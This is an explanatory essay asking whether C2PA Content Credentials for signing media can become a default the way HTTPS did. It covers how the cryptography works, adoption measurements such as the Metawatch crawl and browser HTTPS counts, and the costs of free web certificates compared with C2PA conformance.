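# Whether provenance signing of media can become the default the way HTTPS did

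## What HTTPS and media credentials do, and what "default" means

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a web browser and a website. Netscape, an early browser company, introduced it in 1994, and for about twenty years most sites used it only for passwords and payments, if at all. Then, in roughly a decade, it went from a minority of page visits to nearly all. Content Credentials, which are newer and far rarer, are signed records attached to an image, video or sound file that describe how the file was made and what people did to it afterwards. They follow an open standard published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Founders of two earlier projects set up the coalition in February 2021, and version 1.0 of its standard followed in January 2022 (Kaye and Dixon, 2025, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*). Its steering committee now includes Adobe, the BBC, Google,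 Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, and IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, counts over 400 other members.

Supporters of C2PA hope that signing will spread through media the way HTTPS spread through the web. The hope has a technical basis, because the two systems share most of their components.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file by a fixed, public procedure. The SHA-256 procedure turns any file, whether a line of text or a two-hour film, into 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash. Changing one pixel of an image produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a SHA-256 hash. Anyone who has the original file's hash can therefore check whether another file is an exact copy.

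On its own this stops accidents and not forgers, since a forger who alters the file can compute a new hash as easily as anyone else. Digital signatures deal with that. The signer generates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. With m for the message and H(m) for its hash, signing and checking look like this:

signature = Sign(private key, H(m))

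Verify(public key, H(m), signature) = yes or no

If a signature passes the check against a public key, a holder of the matching private key signed exactly this message. No known method lets today's computers derive the private key from the public key.

Checking software still has to establish whose key it is, because anyone can generate a key pair and claim that it belongs to a bank. A certificate is a signed file that ties a public key to a name. The organisation that checks the applicant and signs the file is a certificate authority (CA). The CA's own key usually has a certificate from another CA, so the software follows the chain of signatures until it reaches a CA on its makers' list of trusted CAs. Each signature can be checked mathematically, but deciding which CAs belong on the list is a matter of judgement and governance.

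### One visit to a website

An older C2PA explainer for the public uses the group's own site, c2pa.org, as an example. Before issuing the site's certificate, the certificate authority (CA) confirmed that the applicant controlled the domain. CAs typically do this by having the applicant place a particular code on the site or in the domain's records. When somebody later visits the site, the following happens in a fraction of a second.

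1. The browser opens a connection and sends a fresh random number together with its half of a key exchange, a calculation that lets two parties arrive at the same secret over a line on which others can listen.
2. The site returns its own half, its certificate, and a signature over everything the two sides have exchanged so far.
3. The browser checks that the certificate names c2pa.org, that its dates cover today, and that the chain of signatures ends at a CA on the browser's trusted list. It also checks the signature over the exchange against the public key in the certificate. Certificates are public and anyone can copy one, so this is the check that shows the machine at the other end to hold the private key.
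4. Both sides derive the same encryption keys and use them for all further traffic.

If a check in step 3 fails, the browser shows a full-page warning in place of the site.

A successful HTTPS visit to c2pa.org proves that the visitor has reached whoever controls that domain, and that nobody along the line can read or alter the traffic. It doesn't prove that the person in control is honest or that the page is accurate. A fraudster who registers a name one letter away from a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, because the fraudster does control that name.

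### One photo from camera to reader

When a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA, the camera writes a signed record, called a manifest, into the image file. In its technical specification, C2PA (2026) divides the manifest into three parts. The assertions are individual statements, such as details of the camera, a thumbnail and perhaps the location. The claim lists those assertions with a hash of each. The claim signature is the camera's digital signature over the claim. In a white paper on common questions about the standard, C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard assertions, two of which every ordinary manifest must contain. One lists the actions performed, such as "created" or "edited". The other, the hard binding, holds a hash of the file, excluding the bytes that contain the manifest.

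The nesting makes tampering visible. If someone changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the hash in the binding. If they update that hash, the binding no longer matches the claim, and if they then update the claim, the signature fails. They would need the camera's private key to sign the altered claim.

C2PA removed references to human and organisational identity from its standard with version 2.0 in January 2024. Its trusted CAs now issue certificates to hardware and software products, so the certificate names a product rather than a person or organisation. A photographer or publisher who wants their own name included has to add a separate identity assertion and sign it with a second certificate, as IPTC recommends newsrooms do.

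An HTTPS signature is needed only during a single connection, but a photograph may circulate for decades after the camera's certificate has expired. C2PA addresses this with a trusted time-stamp, a signed statement from an outside authority that the manifest existed at a given moment. Anyone who checks the photograph later can then see that the certificate was valid at that moment. A camera with no internet connection can get the time-stamp afterwards, as long as its certificate has not yet expired.

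Next the picture goes to an editor, who crops and brightens it in a program that also supports C2PA. The saved file no longer matches the camera's hash, so the program has to create a new manifest while keeping the camera's. It first checks the camera's manifest against the original file. It then stores that manifest as an "ingredient" of the new picture, records the edits and the result of the check, hashes the new file, and signs all of this with its own certificate. The published picture now carries two manifests, and only the newer one matches the file. According to C2PA's current explainer, the original file is usually absent, so nobody who receives the picture later can repeat the check on the camera's hash. The reader depends on the editing program having done it properly.

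Finally, the reader's software hashes the picture and compares the result with the binding, verifies the signature, and traces the signer's certificate to the C2PA Trust List, the list of CAs whose certificates C2PA software accepts. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three results. "Valid" means that the record and file are intact, though the signer's certificate may not trace to the list. "Trusted" means that they are intact and the certificate does trace to the list. "No Content Credentials found" covers both a file that was never signed and a file that lost its manifest before reaching the reader, and the software cannot tell which.

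Newsrooms may never produce the full chain. IPTC advises publishers to remove every earlier manifest when they publish and sign a new one of their own, which it calls "clean slate stamping", because a camera's record can contain the place and exact time of capture and might expose a source. Few tools yet implement the standard's method for redacting such details. The advice seems sound, but readers of the published picture then see only the newsroom's record and again have to trust the newsroom.

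A valid and trusted credential proves that a named signer made the record and that the file has not changed since, but the record can still be wrong. *C2PA Investigations* (2025), by the software developer Tim Bray, examines a real photograph that a friend took on a Leica and Bray edited in Lightroom, Adobe's photo program. The Leica record had the wrong date because the friend had not set the camera's clock. It also gave a focal length of zero and listed a lens adapter that the friend was fairly sure had not been attached. Even a correct record does not show whether the scene was staged or the camera was pointed at a screen. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, one of C2PA's founders, states that validated provenance does not prove that content is true, and that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer.

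Both systems help verify where something came from, but not whether it is honest. This limitation matters more to someone viewing a news picture than to a bank's customer. The customer mostly wants to know whether a website belongs to the bank, which HTTPS comes close to establishing. The viewer wants to know whether the pictured event happened, and a credential helps with that only if the viewer already has an opinion of the signer.

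### Four tests of "default"

Alex Bores, a New York Assemblymember and former data scientist, compares media credentials to HTTPS in *Ex-Palantir turned politician Alex Bores says AI deepfakes are a ‘solvable problem’* (Smith, 2025). He says that sceptics in the 1990s doubted people would ever trust financial transactions online, and that certificates resolved the problem. He argues that "basically same technique works for images, video, and for audio", and that C2PA already provides it. But the creator has to attach the record, so he says signing must become "the default option". Once most legitimate media carries a record, he thinks people should be as sceptical of an image without one as they would be of a bank's website that loaded over plain HTTP.

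HTTPS made online banking possible in the 1990s but took another two decades to become the normal way to load a web page, so a working method can exist long before it becomes the default. For media credentials, Bores wants files to be signed by default and people to doubt unsigned files by default, and assumes that the provenance record reaches viewers and that someone looks at it. These are four separate conditions, and a technology can meet one without meeting the others.

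*The signing test* is whether signing happens without anyone choosing it. On the web, large hosting companies automatically obtain and renew certificates for their customers' sites, and many site owners have never thought about it. Signing is also automatic in a few cases for media. Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* that Google's Pixel 10 phones build Content Credentials into every photo from the phone's own camera app. C2PA still describes adoption as opt-in, and it advises buyers to ask vendors whether their product attaches credentials without relying on individuals to switch on a setting.

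*The delivery test* is whether the signature reaches the other end intact. HTTPS passes almost by design, since the browser deals directly with the site and tampering by a machine in between only breaks the connection. A photograph passes through upload forms, resizing software and other people's screenshots, any of which can strip the manifest. IPTC gives the example of LinkedIn, which shows a small "cr" pin on images with valid credentials but displays a copy that no longer contains them, so a user who saves that copy cannot check it anywhere else.

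*The checking test* is whether software verifies the signature automatically. Every mainstream browser does so on every HTTPS connection, before it shows the page. IPTC reports that media credentials do not appear to users by default. A reader needs a browser plug-in or must visit one of the few sites that display them. Young and colleagues recommend that social media sites check and display manifests by default.

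*The absence test* is whether a missing signature counts as a warning. HTTPS passes this test too, because the major browsers label plain HTTP pages as not secure. C2PA has been moving uneasily in the same direction. In its older explainer, C2PA answered "No" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials. In the current version it answers "Maybe", though it still says it does not want a two-tier system in which unsigned media is always less trusted. The July 2026 guidance tells readers to treat content with missing credentials "cautiously". IPTC hopes that the absence of credentials will one day be a sufficient signal. Young and colleagues want more research on display and media literacy, partly so that genuine media without provenance keeps the credibility it deserves.

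flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, a security blogger's reply to Bores, argues that the absence test is where the comparison collapses. For C2PA to work as HTTPS does, platforms would have to refuse to display unsigned content, and that would leave institutions with a trust signal and everyone else under suspicion. The first half overstates the case, because browsers still load plain HTTP pages and only label them. The worry about suspicion is better founded, and a little arithmetic shows when it applies.

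Suppose that a share s of honest pictures reaches viewers with a valid manifest, and that no fake does. A missing manifest then multiplies the odds that a picture is fake by 1/(1 − s). This factor is 20 when s is 95%, which makes doubt reasonable, but only about 1.05 when s is 5%, so the viewer learns almost nothing from a missing manifest. The share s depends on both signing and delivery. If cameras and programs sign half of all honest pictures and half of those manifests survive delivery, s is 25% and the factor is only 1.33. Assuming that no fake has a valid manifest also overstates the factor, because OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all attach credentials to what their AI tools generate, and every fake that arrives with such credentials makes a missing manifest weaker evidence of fakery.

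Bores's bank example is persuasive because a bank's site always uses HTTPS. For that site s is practically 1, and its customers have years of visits to compare with. Viewers have no comparable history with a stranger's photo of a street protest, and as long as few honest pictures carry a manifest, a warning on unsigned media would appear on nearly all the honest ones.

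## How much of the web is encrypted and how much media is signed

A viewer learns something from a missing manifest only when most genuine pictures carry one, so it matters how many do today. Browser makers have counted encrypted page loads for more than a decade. Only partial counts exist for signed media, and all are below 1%.

### The HTTPS curve

Chrome loaded roughly 30 to 45% of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and 95 to 99% by about 2020, and the share has hardly moved since. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer et al., 2025) takes these figures from Google's public report. *The State of https Adoption on the Web* (Kerschbaumer, Braun et al., February 2025), a Mozilla study, reports that HTTPS accounted for under 30% of Firefox page loads in 2014 and that the share doubled between 2016 and 2019 before growth slowed.

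HTTPS passed half of page loads around the end of 2016. In the week ending 6 February 2017, Chrome on Windows used it for 63% of page loads in the United States and for 48 to 58% in ten other large countries, including Germany, India and Brazil. Japan (36%) and South Korea (29%) were far behind. Felt, Barnes and colleagues published these figures in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017) and found that the desktop share had grown by more than ten percentage points in 2016. They predicted that desktop browsing would be largely encrypted within two years, which was about right. They also predicted that less popular sites would need five more years unless a tool or hosting service produced a breakthrough.

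### Page loads and sites

Felt and colleagues used counters built into Chrome and Firefox. Each time a page finishes loading, the browser adds one to an HTTP or HTTPS tally on the user's machine. It later sends the totals to its maker, along with the user's country and operating system but no browsing history. Chrome reported these totals unless the user switched reporting off, which gave the team data on billions of page loads. Firefox users had to switch reporting on, and 0.7% had done so.

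The measured share of HTTPS depends a good deal on what counts as a page load. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who search on Google, which uses HTTPS, and then visit the same nine results, all on plain HTTP. One opens each result in a new tab, so one load in ten is HTTPS. The other returns to Google after every result, so about half of the loads are HTTPS. Sites such as Facebook also replace their content without loading a new page, so an hour there may produce a single load. When Chrome counted these in-page navigations as well, the HTTPS share for American users on Windows rose from 63% to 77%. Measured by how long pages were in front of the user, the share was 76%.

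The other method is to test websites directly. In February 2017, Mozilla's scanning tool found that 40% of about a million sites on a widely used popularity list supported HTTPS, up from 30% ten months earlier. Only 10% used it by default, meaning they redirected visitors from plain HTTP to HTTPS. More popular sites were more likely to support it: 87% of the top 100 did, compared with 60% of the top 10,000 and 51% of the top 100,000.

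Page loads give a higher figure than sites because visits concentrate on a few popular sites, which adopted HTTPS first. Let v_i be site i's share of all visits, and let h_i be 1 if that site uses HTTPS and 0 if it doesn't. With N sites in total,

share of page loads = Σ v_i h_i

share of sites = (1/N) Σ h_i

Suppose 100 sites out of a million receive half of all page loads. If 90 of those 100 use HTTPS, and 40% of the rest do, then 65% of page loads use HTTPS although only 40% of sites do. The engineering teams at those 100 sites could greatly increase the share of page loads that use HTTPS, but increasing the share of sites depends on hundreds of thousands of site owners.

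Mirian, Thompson and colleagues studied those owners in *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (2018). Their August 2017 scan found HTTPS on 60% of the 10,000 most popular sites and 45% of the other 990,000. They suspected that a site's age might explain some of the difference, either because old sites resist change or because their operators have more experience. To check, they dated 100 popular and 100 less popular sites by hand, using archived pages and ownership records. Age had little relation to HTTPS support, and an automated check of a much larger set of domain records gave the same result. Cost and the choice of hosting company did correlate with HTTPS support.

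### What remains unencrypted

Kerschbaumer and colleagues studied page loads by more than 140 million Firefox users from 7 January to 3 February 2025. They found that 90.4% of loads started as HTTPS, and that sites and browsers upgraded another 1.7%. A further 5.5% went to local addresses, such as a home router's settings page, for which public CAs cannot issue certificates. The remaining 2.4% went over plain HTTP. Excluding local addresses, HTTPS carried about 97.5% of loads.

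Chrome's figures are consistent with this. Thompson and colleagues put HTTPS use on public sites at nearly 97% on Linux, 98% on Windows and over 99% on Android and Mac. Including private addresses lowers the Linux figure to 84%. Much of the remaining unencrypted traffic therefore goes to routers and company intranets.

The measured share of page loads that use HTTPS still depends on the counter and, even more, on the country. An older Firefox counter, which treats errors and redirects differently and gives lower figures, showed a little over 80% at the end of 2024. In early 2025, HTTPS carried 98.0% of page loads in Denmark, 51.2% in Sudan, and an average of 72.2% across ten of the countries that the UN lists as least developed. Japan and South Korea, which lagged in 2017, had reached 93.8% and 91.2%.

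### Signed pictures on news sites

The closest equivalent to a site scan for media is IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly crawl of news publishers. On 1 November 2026, the crawler checked 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries and found manifests in 40 of them (0.54%).

According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), the crawler takes up to 20 of the newest articles from each site and fetches one lead image per article, skipping smaller pictures in the text. This should raise the figure, since the lead image is the most likely to have come from an agency with its metadata intact. The figure could be off in either direction because another 77 sites on the list blocked the crawler, failed to respond or had no recent articles it could find, and because some publishers send crawlers a different file from the one readers get. A finished web page also doesn't show whether a publisher lost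 a manifest or never had one.

The share was 0.09% in May 2026, when the crawler found four signed images, and 0.22% in July, when it found 15 among 6,845. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) sorts such images into five groups:

- valid, meaning that the signature checks out, the file is unchanged and the signer is on the crawler's trust list
- modified, usually because a delivery network recompressed the picture after signing
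- expired, when the signing certificate has run out
- untrusted issuer, when the manifest is sound but the signer is not on the crawler's list
- other failures

In July, 13 of the 15 manifests were valid, one was modified and one had expired. In the November run, IPTC (2026) found manifests on four of the five pictures it sampled from its own website, and all four had expired.

Counts this small are imprecise. For 40 images, sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.4 to 0.7%, and the true uncertainty is wider because images from one publisher tend to pass through the same software.

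OpenAI had signed six of July's 15 signed pictures, IPTC four, Adobe three and the design company Canva two. No camera maker had signed any. Apart from IPTC's own, the pictures came from outlets such as Kloop in Kyrgyzstan, *The Astana Times* in Kazakhstan and *Le Pays* in Chad. IPTC's *Digital Source Type*, which lists the origins declared in manifests in the latest data, has 12 entries for AI generation, six for editing with generative AI and one for capture by a camera. These entries count recorded steps, and one picture can have several. Still, most signed images on news sites seem to be AI illustrations that kept the manifest their generator gave them. Manifests used to authenticate real photographs, the use Bores has in mind, are rare in this data.

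A second count comes from FotoForensics, a website where people upload pictures they want examined for manipulation. *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, written around July 2026 by the software engineer Goedecke, cites the site's figures as about a dozen signed images a week, or some 600 of the 900,000 it processes in a year. That is 0.07%, and again nearly all of them are AI-made. This sample doesn't represent the web either, because people upload pictures they already doubt. The trend is unclear. *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, written by the site's founder, Neal Krawetz, in July 2024 at the latest, reports that FotoForensics had received over 2,500 signed pictures. At 600 a year that would have taken more than four years, but version 1.0 of the standard was then only two and a half years old. Either the rate has fallen or the two counts include different things.

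### Which products sign

Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to write manifests, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Later products differ widely in what they sign and for whom. The table below takes its information on cameras from *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* (2025), a news report on the Pixel 10 launch, and on Samsung from PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (June 2025). The entries for Adobe and downloadable AI models come from *c2pa adoption status*, an anonymous mid-2026 web page, and deserve less weight.

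| Product | What it signs | As of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 phones | Every photo from the phone's own camera app | September 2025 | Lynch and Hanna |
| OpenAI's image generator | The images it generates | Early 2024 | IPTC |
| Adobe's editing programs | Optional for each file, but on by default for AI-assisted edits in newer versions | Mid-2026 | *c2pa adoption status* |
| Samsung Galaxy S25 phones | Only photos edited with AI | June 2025 | PetaPixel |
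| Some Leica cameras | Photos, for any owner | August 2025 | *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* |
| Nikon and Sony cameras | Photos, for news agencies only | August 2025 | *Google brings Content Credentials to phones for the first time* |
| Apple iPhone | Nothing | July 2026 | Goedecke |
| Stable Diffusion and Flux, AI models that users run themselves | Nothing, unless the user adds a plug-in | Mid-2026 | *c2pa adoption status* |

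Google, Microsoft and Adobe also attach credentials to the output of their AI tools. It is less clear whether Midjourney does. In early 2024 IPTC named it among the companies that would label generated images with IPTC metadata, but that label can sit in an unsigned text field that anyone can edit.

The list of cameras has also lost one model, the Nikon Z6 III. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025 after a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that it could be made to sign an AI image (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*).

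As the table shows, the big AI companies sign by default, while ordinary photographs mostly go unsigned. PetaPixel called Samsung's version of this backward, arguing that proving a photo real is easy and proving one fake is hard, so signing should start with real photos. Fakes would then stand out because they had no manifest. Goedecke reaches much the same view, arguing that if only AI images are signed, anyone who wants to pass one off as a photograph just removes the signature. Both arguments seem right about deception, though a label on AI images still helps viewers when nobody is trying to fool them.

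### Why so many devices produce so few signed files

Advocates tend to measure progress by products and members. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the standard, reports over 6,000 members in its yearly review, *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. The review also says the Pixel 10 brought provenance to millions of people, but it gives no count of signed files.

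"Devices that can sign" corresponds to the share of browsers and server programs that can use encryption. That share was close to 100% years before HTTPS use began to climb, so it was a poor measure of adoption. Mirian and colleagues note that all major browsers and web servers had supported HTTPS for many years by 2017, when most of the sites they scanned still did not offer it. "Files signed at creation" resembles the share of sites with HTTPS, and "files that reach viewers signed" resembles the share of page loads over HTTPS.

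Signing is further behind on the last measure than its list of products suggests, partly because few people turn on optional features. Firefox has a stricter setting that blocks plain HTTP unless the user agrees to it. Kerschbaumer and colleagues report that only about two million users ever switched it on, and a third of those switched it off again. Signing will probably do no better on cameras where the owner has to turn it on in a menu, or where it is available only to agencies with a special arrangement.

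Media also has no equivalent of the server upgrade. When a newspaper moved its website to HTTPS, its whole archive travelled over encrypted connections, including ten-year-old articles. A phone that signs photos affects only new photos taken with it, and older photos remain in circulation. The newspaper could sign its archive itself, but those manifests would start in the newsroom and contain no record from the camera. People also replace their phones slowly, and Google sells far fewer phones than Apple or Samsung.

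Provenance data also has to stay in the file when a picture is published. In Metawatch, 377 of 477 publishers had no embedded metadata of any kind on the images sampled, and only 9.9% of images in the November run carried any of the older, unsigned IPTC fields. If the software that strips this metadata also removes manifests, most news readers would have nothing to check even if every camera signed its pictures, unless publishers signed the finished pictures themselves. A few broadcasters have begun to do so. At a meeting in Tokyo in October 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster disclosed that it had used C2PA in production for a year (IPTC, 2026).

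PetaPixel spoke to every camera manufacturer over the year to June 2025 and found many in a "wait and see" mode on provenance signing. They wanted news organisations to adopt it first, while news organisations wanted more cameras to support it.

Nobody has a figure for the share of media views that are of signed files, comparable to the share of page loads that use HTTPS. Chrome could count HTTPS because it already verifies every connection, whereas most software that displays pictures doesn't check for a manifest. Like a scan of websites, Metawatch gives a picture on a little-read site the same weight as one that millions of people see. The social networks could produce a figure weighted by views, since they know what users upload and how often others see it.

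### Where media signing sits on the curve

Media signing is less common than HTTPS was at any point in the measured record. Browser records begin in 2014, when HTTPS already carried more than a fifth of page loads in every one of them. Website scans start lower, with 5% of the million sites using HTTPS by default in April 2016, but the share of news images that are signed is only about a tenth of that. C2PA was nearly five years old in November 2026, as HTTPS was in 1999, but browser records don't go back far enough to compare the two at that age.

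The recent growth in Metawatch is also a poor guide to future adoption, because the entire increase consists of 25 pictures. The share of lead images carrying a manifest rose about two and a half times between July and November 2026, and at that pace it would reach half by the summer of 2028.

Two add-ons to HTTPS were about equally rare when Felt and colleagues scanned a million sites in February 2017. About 0.3% of the sites were on the preload list, a list built into browsers of sites they must contact only over HTTPS. About 0.5% used key pinning, with which a site tells browsers which certificates to accept for it. Chrome and Firefox have since dropped key pinning, while the preload list grew to about 106,000 domains by early 2025. That is still a tiny fraction of all sites, but Kerschbaumer and colleagues note that the list includes all the top sites, which receive most of the web's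 traffic.

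## What it costs to adopt: free web certificates and the price of signing media

Among less popular sites, HTTPS support was correlated with cost and the choice of hosting company. Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority (CA) that issues free certificates automatically, removed much of that cost. Grove argues for the same approach to media in *Free C2PA Claim Signing Certificates*, and SSL.com, the CA that Grove founded and runs, now gives away some signing certificates. But certificates are a small part of what it takes to sign media, so making them free will probably change less than it did on the web.

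### HTTPS before Let's Encrypt

In 2015 the five largest certificate authorities (CAs) that charged for certificates asked an average of $178 a year to cover one domain name, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019). Prices ranged from $69 at GoDaddy to $399 at Symantec, although browsers treated these basic certificates identically. A "wildcard" certificate, which covers all of a site's subdomains, averaged $766. StartCom, another CA, had offered free certificates to non-commercial sites since 2011 but charged to revoke them. That became a problem in 2014, when the Heartbleed bug exposed private keys on many servers and their owners had to revoke the old certificates.

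Besides paying the fee, an administrator had to generate a key pair, put the public key and the site's name into a request file, prove control of the domain, wait (sometimes for days), and then install the certificate together with the chain linking it to a trusted CA. In usability studies, installation alone often took over an hour. Administrators had to repeat the process every year or so, and about one certificate in five expired before its owner renewed it, so visitors could see a browser warning. A 2013 study found that only 45% of certificates were configured correctly. About 13% had mistakes so serious that some visitors couldn't reach the site.

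A few hundred dollars for a certificate hardly mattered to a large publisher, but making its pages work over HTTPS was harder. A news article typically loads pictures, scripts and advertisements from many other companies' servers. If the article loads over HTTPS but one of its scripts loads over plain HTTP, anyone who can intercept the connection can alter the script and take over the page. Browsers call this mixed content. They block such scripts, and for years they withheld the padlock from pages with unencrypted pictures. A publisher therefore had to find the old HTTP links in its archive and persuade its suppliers to offer HTTPS.

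Advertising was the hardest part of that. A network that could deliver ads only over HTTP could not bid for space on an HTTPS page, and publishers feared that fewer bidders would mean lower prices. Free certificates did not solve this problem, which eased only as advertising companies moved to HTTPS.

### How a certificate authority runs without staff

Two groups began work on an automated CA in 2012, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the other at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. They joined forces in May 2013, set up a non-profit company, and opened Let's Encrypt to the public on 3 December 2015. Its central piece is a protocol called ACME (Automated Certificate Management Environment), a fixed exchange of messages between the CA and a program on the site's server. In the most common version the exchange goes like this:

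1. The program generates a key pair for its account and registers the public key with the CA.
2. It sends an order listing the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. For each name, the CA replies with a random token and a choice of challenges.
4. The program puts a file containing the token at a fixed address on the site and tells the CA that it is ready.
5. The CA fetches the file over the internet. If the token is there, the applicant controls the site.
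6. The program sends the public key for the new certificate, and the CA issues the certificate.
7. Before the certificate expires, the program goes through the exchange again. ACME has no separate procedure for renewal.

An owner whose site has no public web server can put the token in the domain's DNS records, the public directory entries that tell browsers where to find a site. In the 90 days before 22 September 2019, Let's Encrypt completed 266 million challenges, 86% of them with the file and 13% with a DNS record. Certbot, a free program from the EFF, also edits the server's settings to install the certificate, a step that many administrators had failed to complete. Let's Encrypt limited certificates to 90 days partly to encourage automatic renewal, since few people would want to renew by hand every quarter.

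An attacker who can reroute traffic between the CA and a site can pass the test in the owner's place. Let's Encrypt responded by experimenting with checks from several parts of the internet at once. In early 2018 the researcher Franz Rosén showed that one type of challenge was unsafe on many shared servers, because a customer could obtain certificates for other customers' domains. Let's Encrypt phased out that challenge. Still, these are faults in checking a simple fact, and engineers can narrow them.

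A new CA also needs browsers to trust it, and that trust can take years to reach older phones. Let's Encrypt looked into buying an established CA's trusted key, at an estimated $1 million to $8 million, and then got IdenTrust, an existing CA, to agree to vouch for its certificates. Nearly every browser accepted them from the start.

Akamai, Cisco, the EFF and Mozilla made the first financial commitments to Let's Encrypt in late 2014. The nonprofit that runs it spent about $3.0 million in 2018, two-thirds of it on staff. Corporate sponsors supplied 83% of that year's funding, grants and large gifts 14%, and individuals 3%. In January 2019, valid Let's Encrypt certificates covered 155 million domain names. That works out to about two cents per name per year, excluding donated services.

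### What free certificates changed

By January 2019 Let's Encrypt had issued 538 million certificates and had more valid ones than all other CAs combined. But Aas and colleagues found that only 3.6% of new encrypted connections by users of Firefox's test version relied on its certificates, because the busiest sites bought theirs elsewhere. Let's Encrypt therefore contributed a lot to the rise in encrypted sites but directly accounted for little of the rise in encrypted page loads.

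It is harder to tell how much of the growth in HTTPS came from Let's Encrypt. Aas and colleagues followed about 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to January 2019. The number without HTTPS fell by 41,780, from 62,142 to 20,362, and 30,229 of the 141,000 sites ended up with Let's Encrypt certificates. If all 30,229 had been new to HTTPS, Let's Encrypt would account for at most 72% of the drop. But they also report that 75% of the long-standing popular sites on Let's Encrypt had earlier used another certificate authority. If that share applies to the 30,229, only about 7,600 were new to HTTPS, less than a fifth of the drop.

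These were established sites, however, and Let's Encrypt was strongest among small ones, where most of its users were new to HTTPS. Browsers were also increasing pressure on HTTP sites in the same years. Aas and colleagues, most of whom helped to build Let's Encrypt, credit it with "significant growth in HTTPS deployment". That seems right for the small sites that Mirian and colleagues found lagging, but less so for the most popular sites. Automation also made certificates more reliable. Among popular sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, 2.2% were serving expired ones, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

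### Hosts that switched for their customers

Many owners of small sites got HTTPS through their hosting company, without ever running Certbot or hearing of ACME. The hosting company controlled the server, and before 2015 such companies often had no way to offer HTTPS or expected customers to upload their own certificates. By 2019 around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their systems, including Squarespace, WordPress and OVH. Unified Layer, the company behind the hosting brands Bluehost and HostGator, hosted nearly 34 million sites that used Let's Encrypt, 27% of all such sites that Aas and colleagues could reach. About half of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates got them through cPanel, a control panel that hosts install for their customers.

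Large hosts needed certificates to be both free and automated. A host with a million customers could not sensibly have bought each one a certificate at $69, or spent an hour setting up each free certificate. Automatic switching by hosts is only part of the explanation, though, because the largest providers that issue certificates for all their customers accounted for only 34% of Let's Encrypt's domains. On general cloud services such as Amazon's, customers mostly chose a certificate authority themselves.

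Content delivery networks, which keep copies of a site on servers around the world, offered another route to HTTPS. Visitors connect to the network's server instead of the owner's, so the network can hold the certificate and encrypt the visitor's connection without any change to the owner's server. Cloudflare, one of the largest, began doing this for customers on its free plan in September 2014, more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened. But the link between the network and the owner's server may remain unencrypted, and the visitor can't tell.

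### What the maker of a camera or program must do

Anyone can write software that follows the C2PA standard. There is no licence fee, according to C2PA's *FAQs*, and free software libraries exist. But a company's records count as trusted only if it has a certificate from a CA on the C2PA Trust List. Those CAs may issue certificates only for products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme, which opened on 4 June 2025.

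The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* and two guides from SSL.com, *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* and *A Guide to Content Authenticity Solutions*, describe the process:

1. The company sends an expression of interest, fills in an application and signs a legal agreement with C2PA.
2. It supplies diagrams and documents showing how the product works, and the product goes through tests of whether it works with other C2PA software.
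3. It completes a security document explaining how the product generates and stores its signing keys, and what stops someone from using it to sign things it shouldn't.
4. Programme staff raise questions. If they are satisfied, they add the product to a public list and send the company a letter of conformance.
5. The company takes the letter to a CA, which checks the applicant's identity and issues the certificate.

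Each approved product has an assurance level, which reflects how well it protects its keys and signing process. Level 1 allows keys in ordinary software and suits editing programs and online services. Level 2 requires dedicated hardware, such as a security chip, that makes keys hard to extract. The Pixel 10 was the first device to reach Level 2, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. C2PA planned four levels and launched with two. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), reporting on a presentation about the programme, says that companies initially described their own infrastructure and that independent checks would come later, so early approvals may rest partly on the applicants' own claims.

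By 14 May 2026, C2PA had approved 54 products from 31 companies. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue. At the first year's pace, working through them would take over three and a half years. Some will drop out and C2PA expects the pace to rise sharply, but the process is still slow compared with a certificate authority's approval of a website, which can take seconds.

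*Why C2PA signing requires more than an SDK* (Shanley, 2026) lists the work that continues after approval: renewing certificates, guarding keys, controlling who can sign, monitoring the service and keeping up with changes to the standard. Shanley writes for DigiCert, a CA that sells a service to do all this, and so has a reason to make the job sound hard. But the risk is real, since a flaw in one model, the Z6 III, led Nikon to revoke its certificate.

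News organisations can avoid most of this by using a product that someone else has already taken through the programme. DigiCert's service, for instance, lets a newsroom's publishing system send a picture and get it back signed.

### Prices, and who pays them

C2PA leaves certificate prices to the certificate authorities, which often quote them only on request. SSL.com's product page, *Sign content credentials that travel with every photo, video and document*, offers one Level 1 certificate free for a year to a company whose product has passed conformance. The company has to ask about Level 2 certificates, certificates for individual devices, and help with conformance.

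The free offer also includes trusted time-stamps, 2,500 a year according to the product page or up to 10,000 according to Grove. That is enough for about seven signed files a day, or 27 at the higher figure. It would suit a start-up testing an app, but a busy picture agency would use it up quickly.

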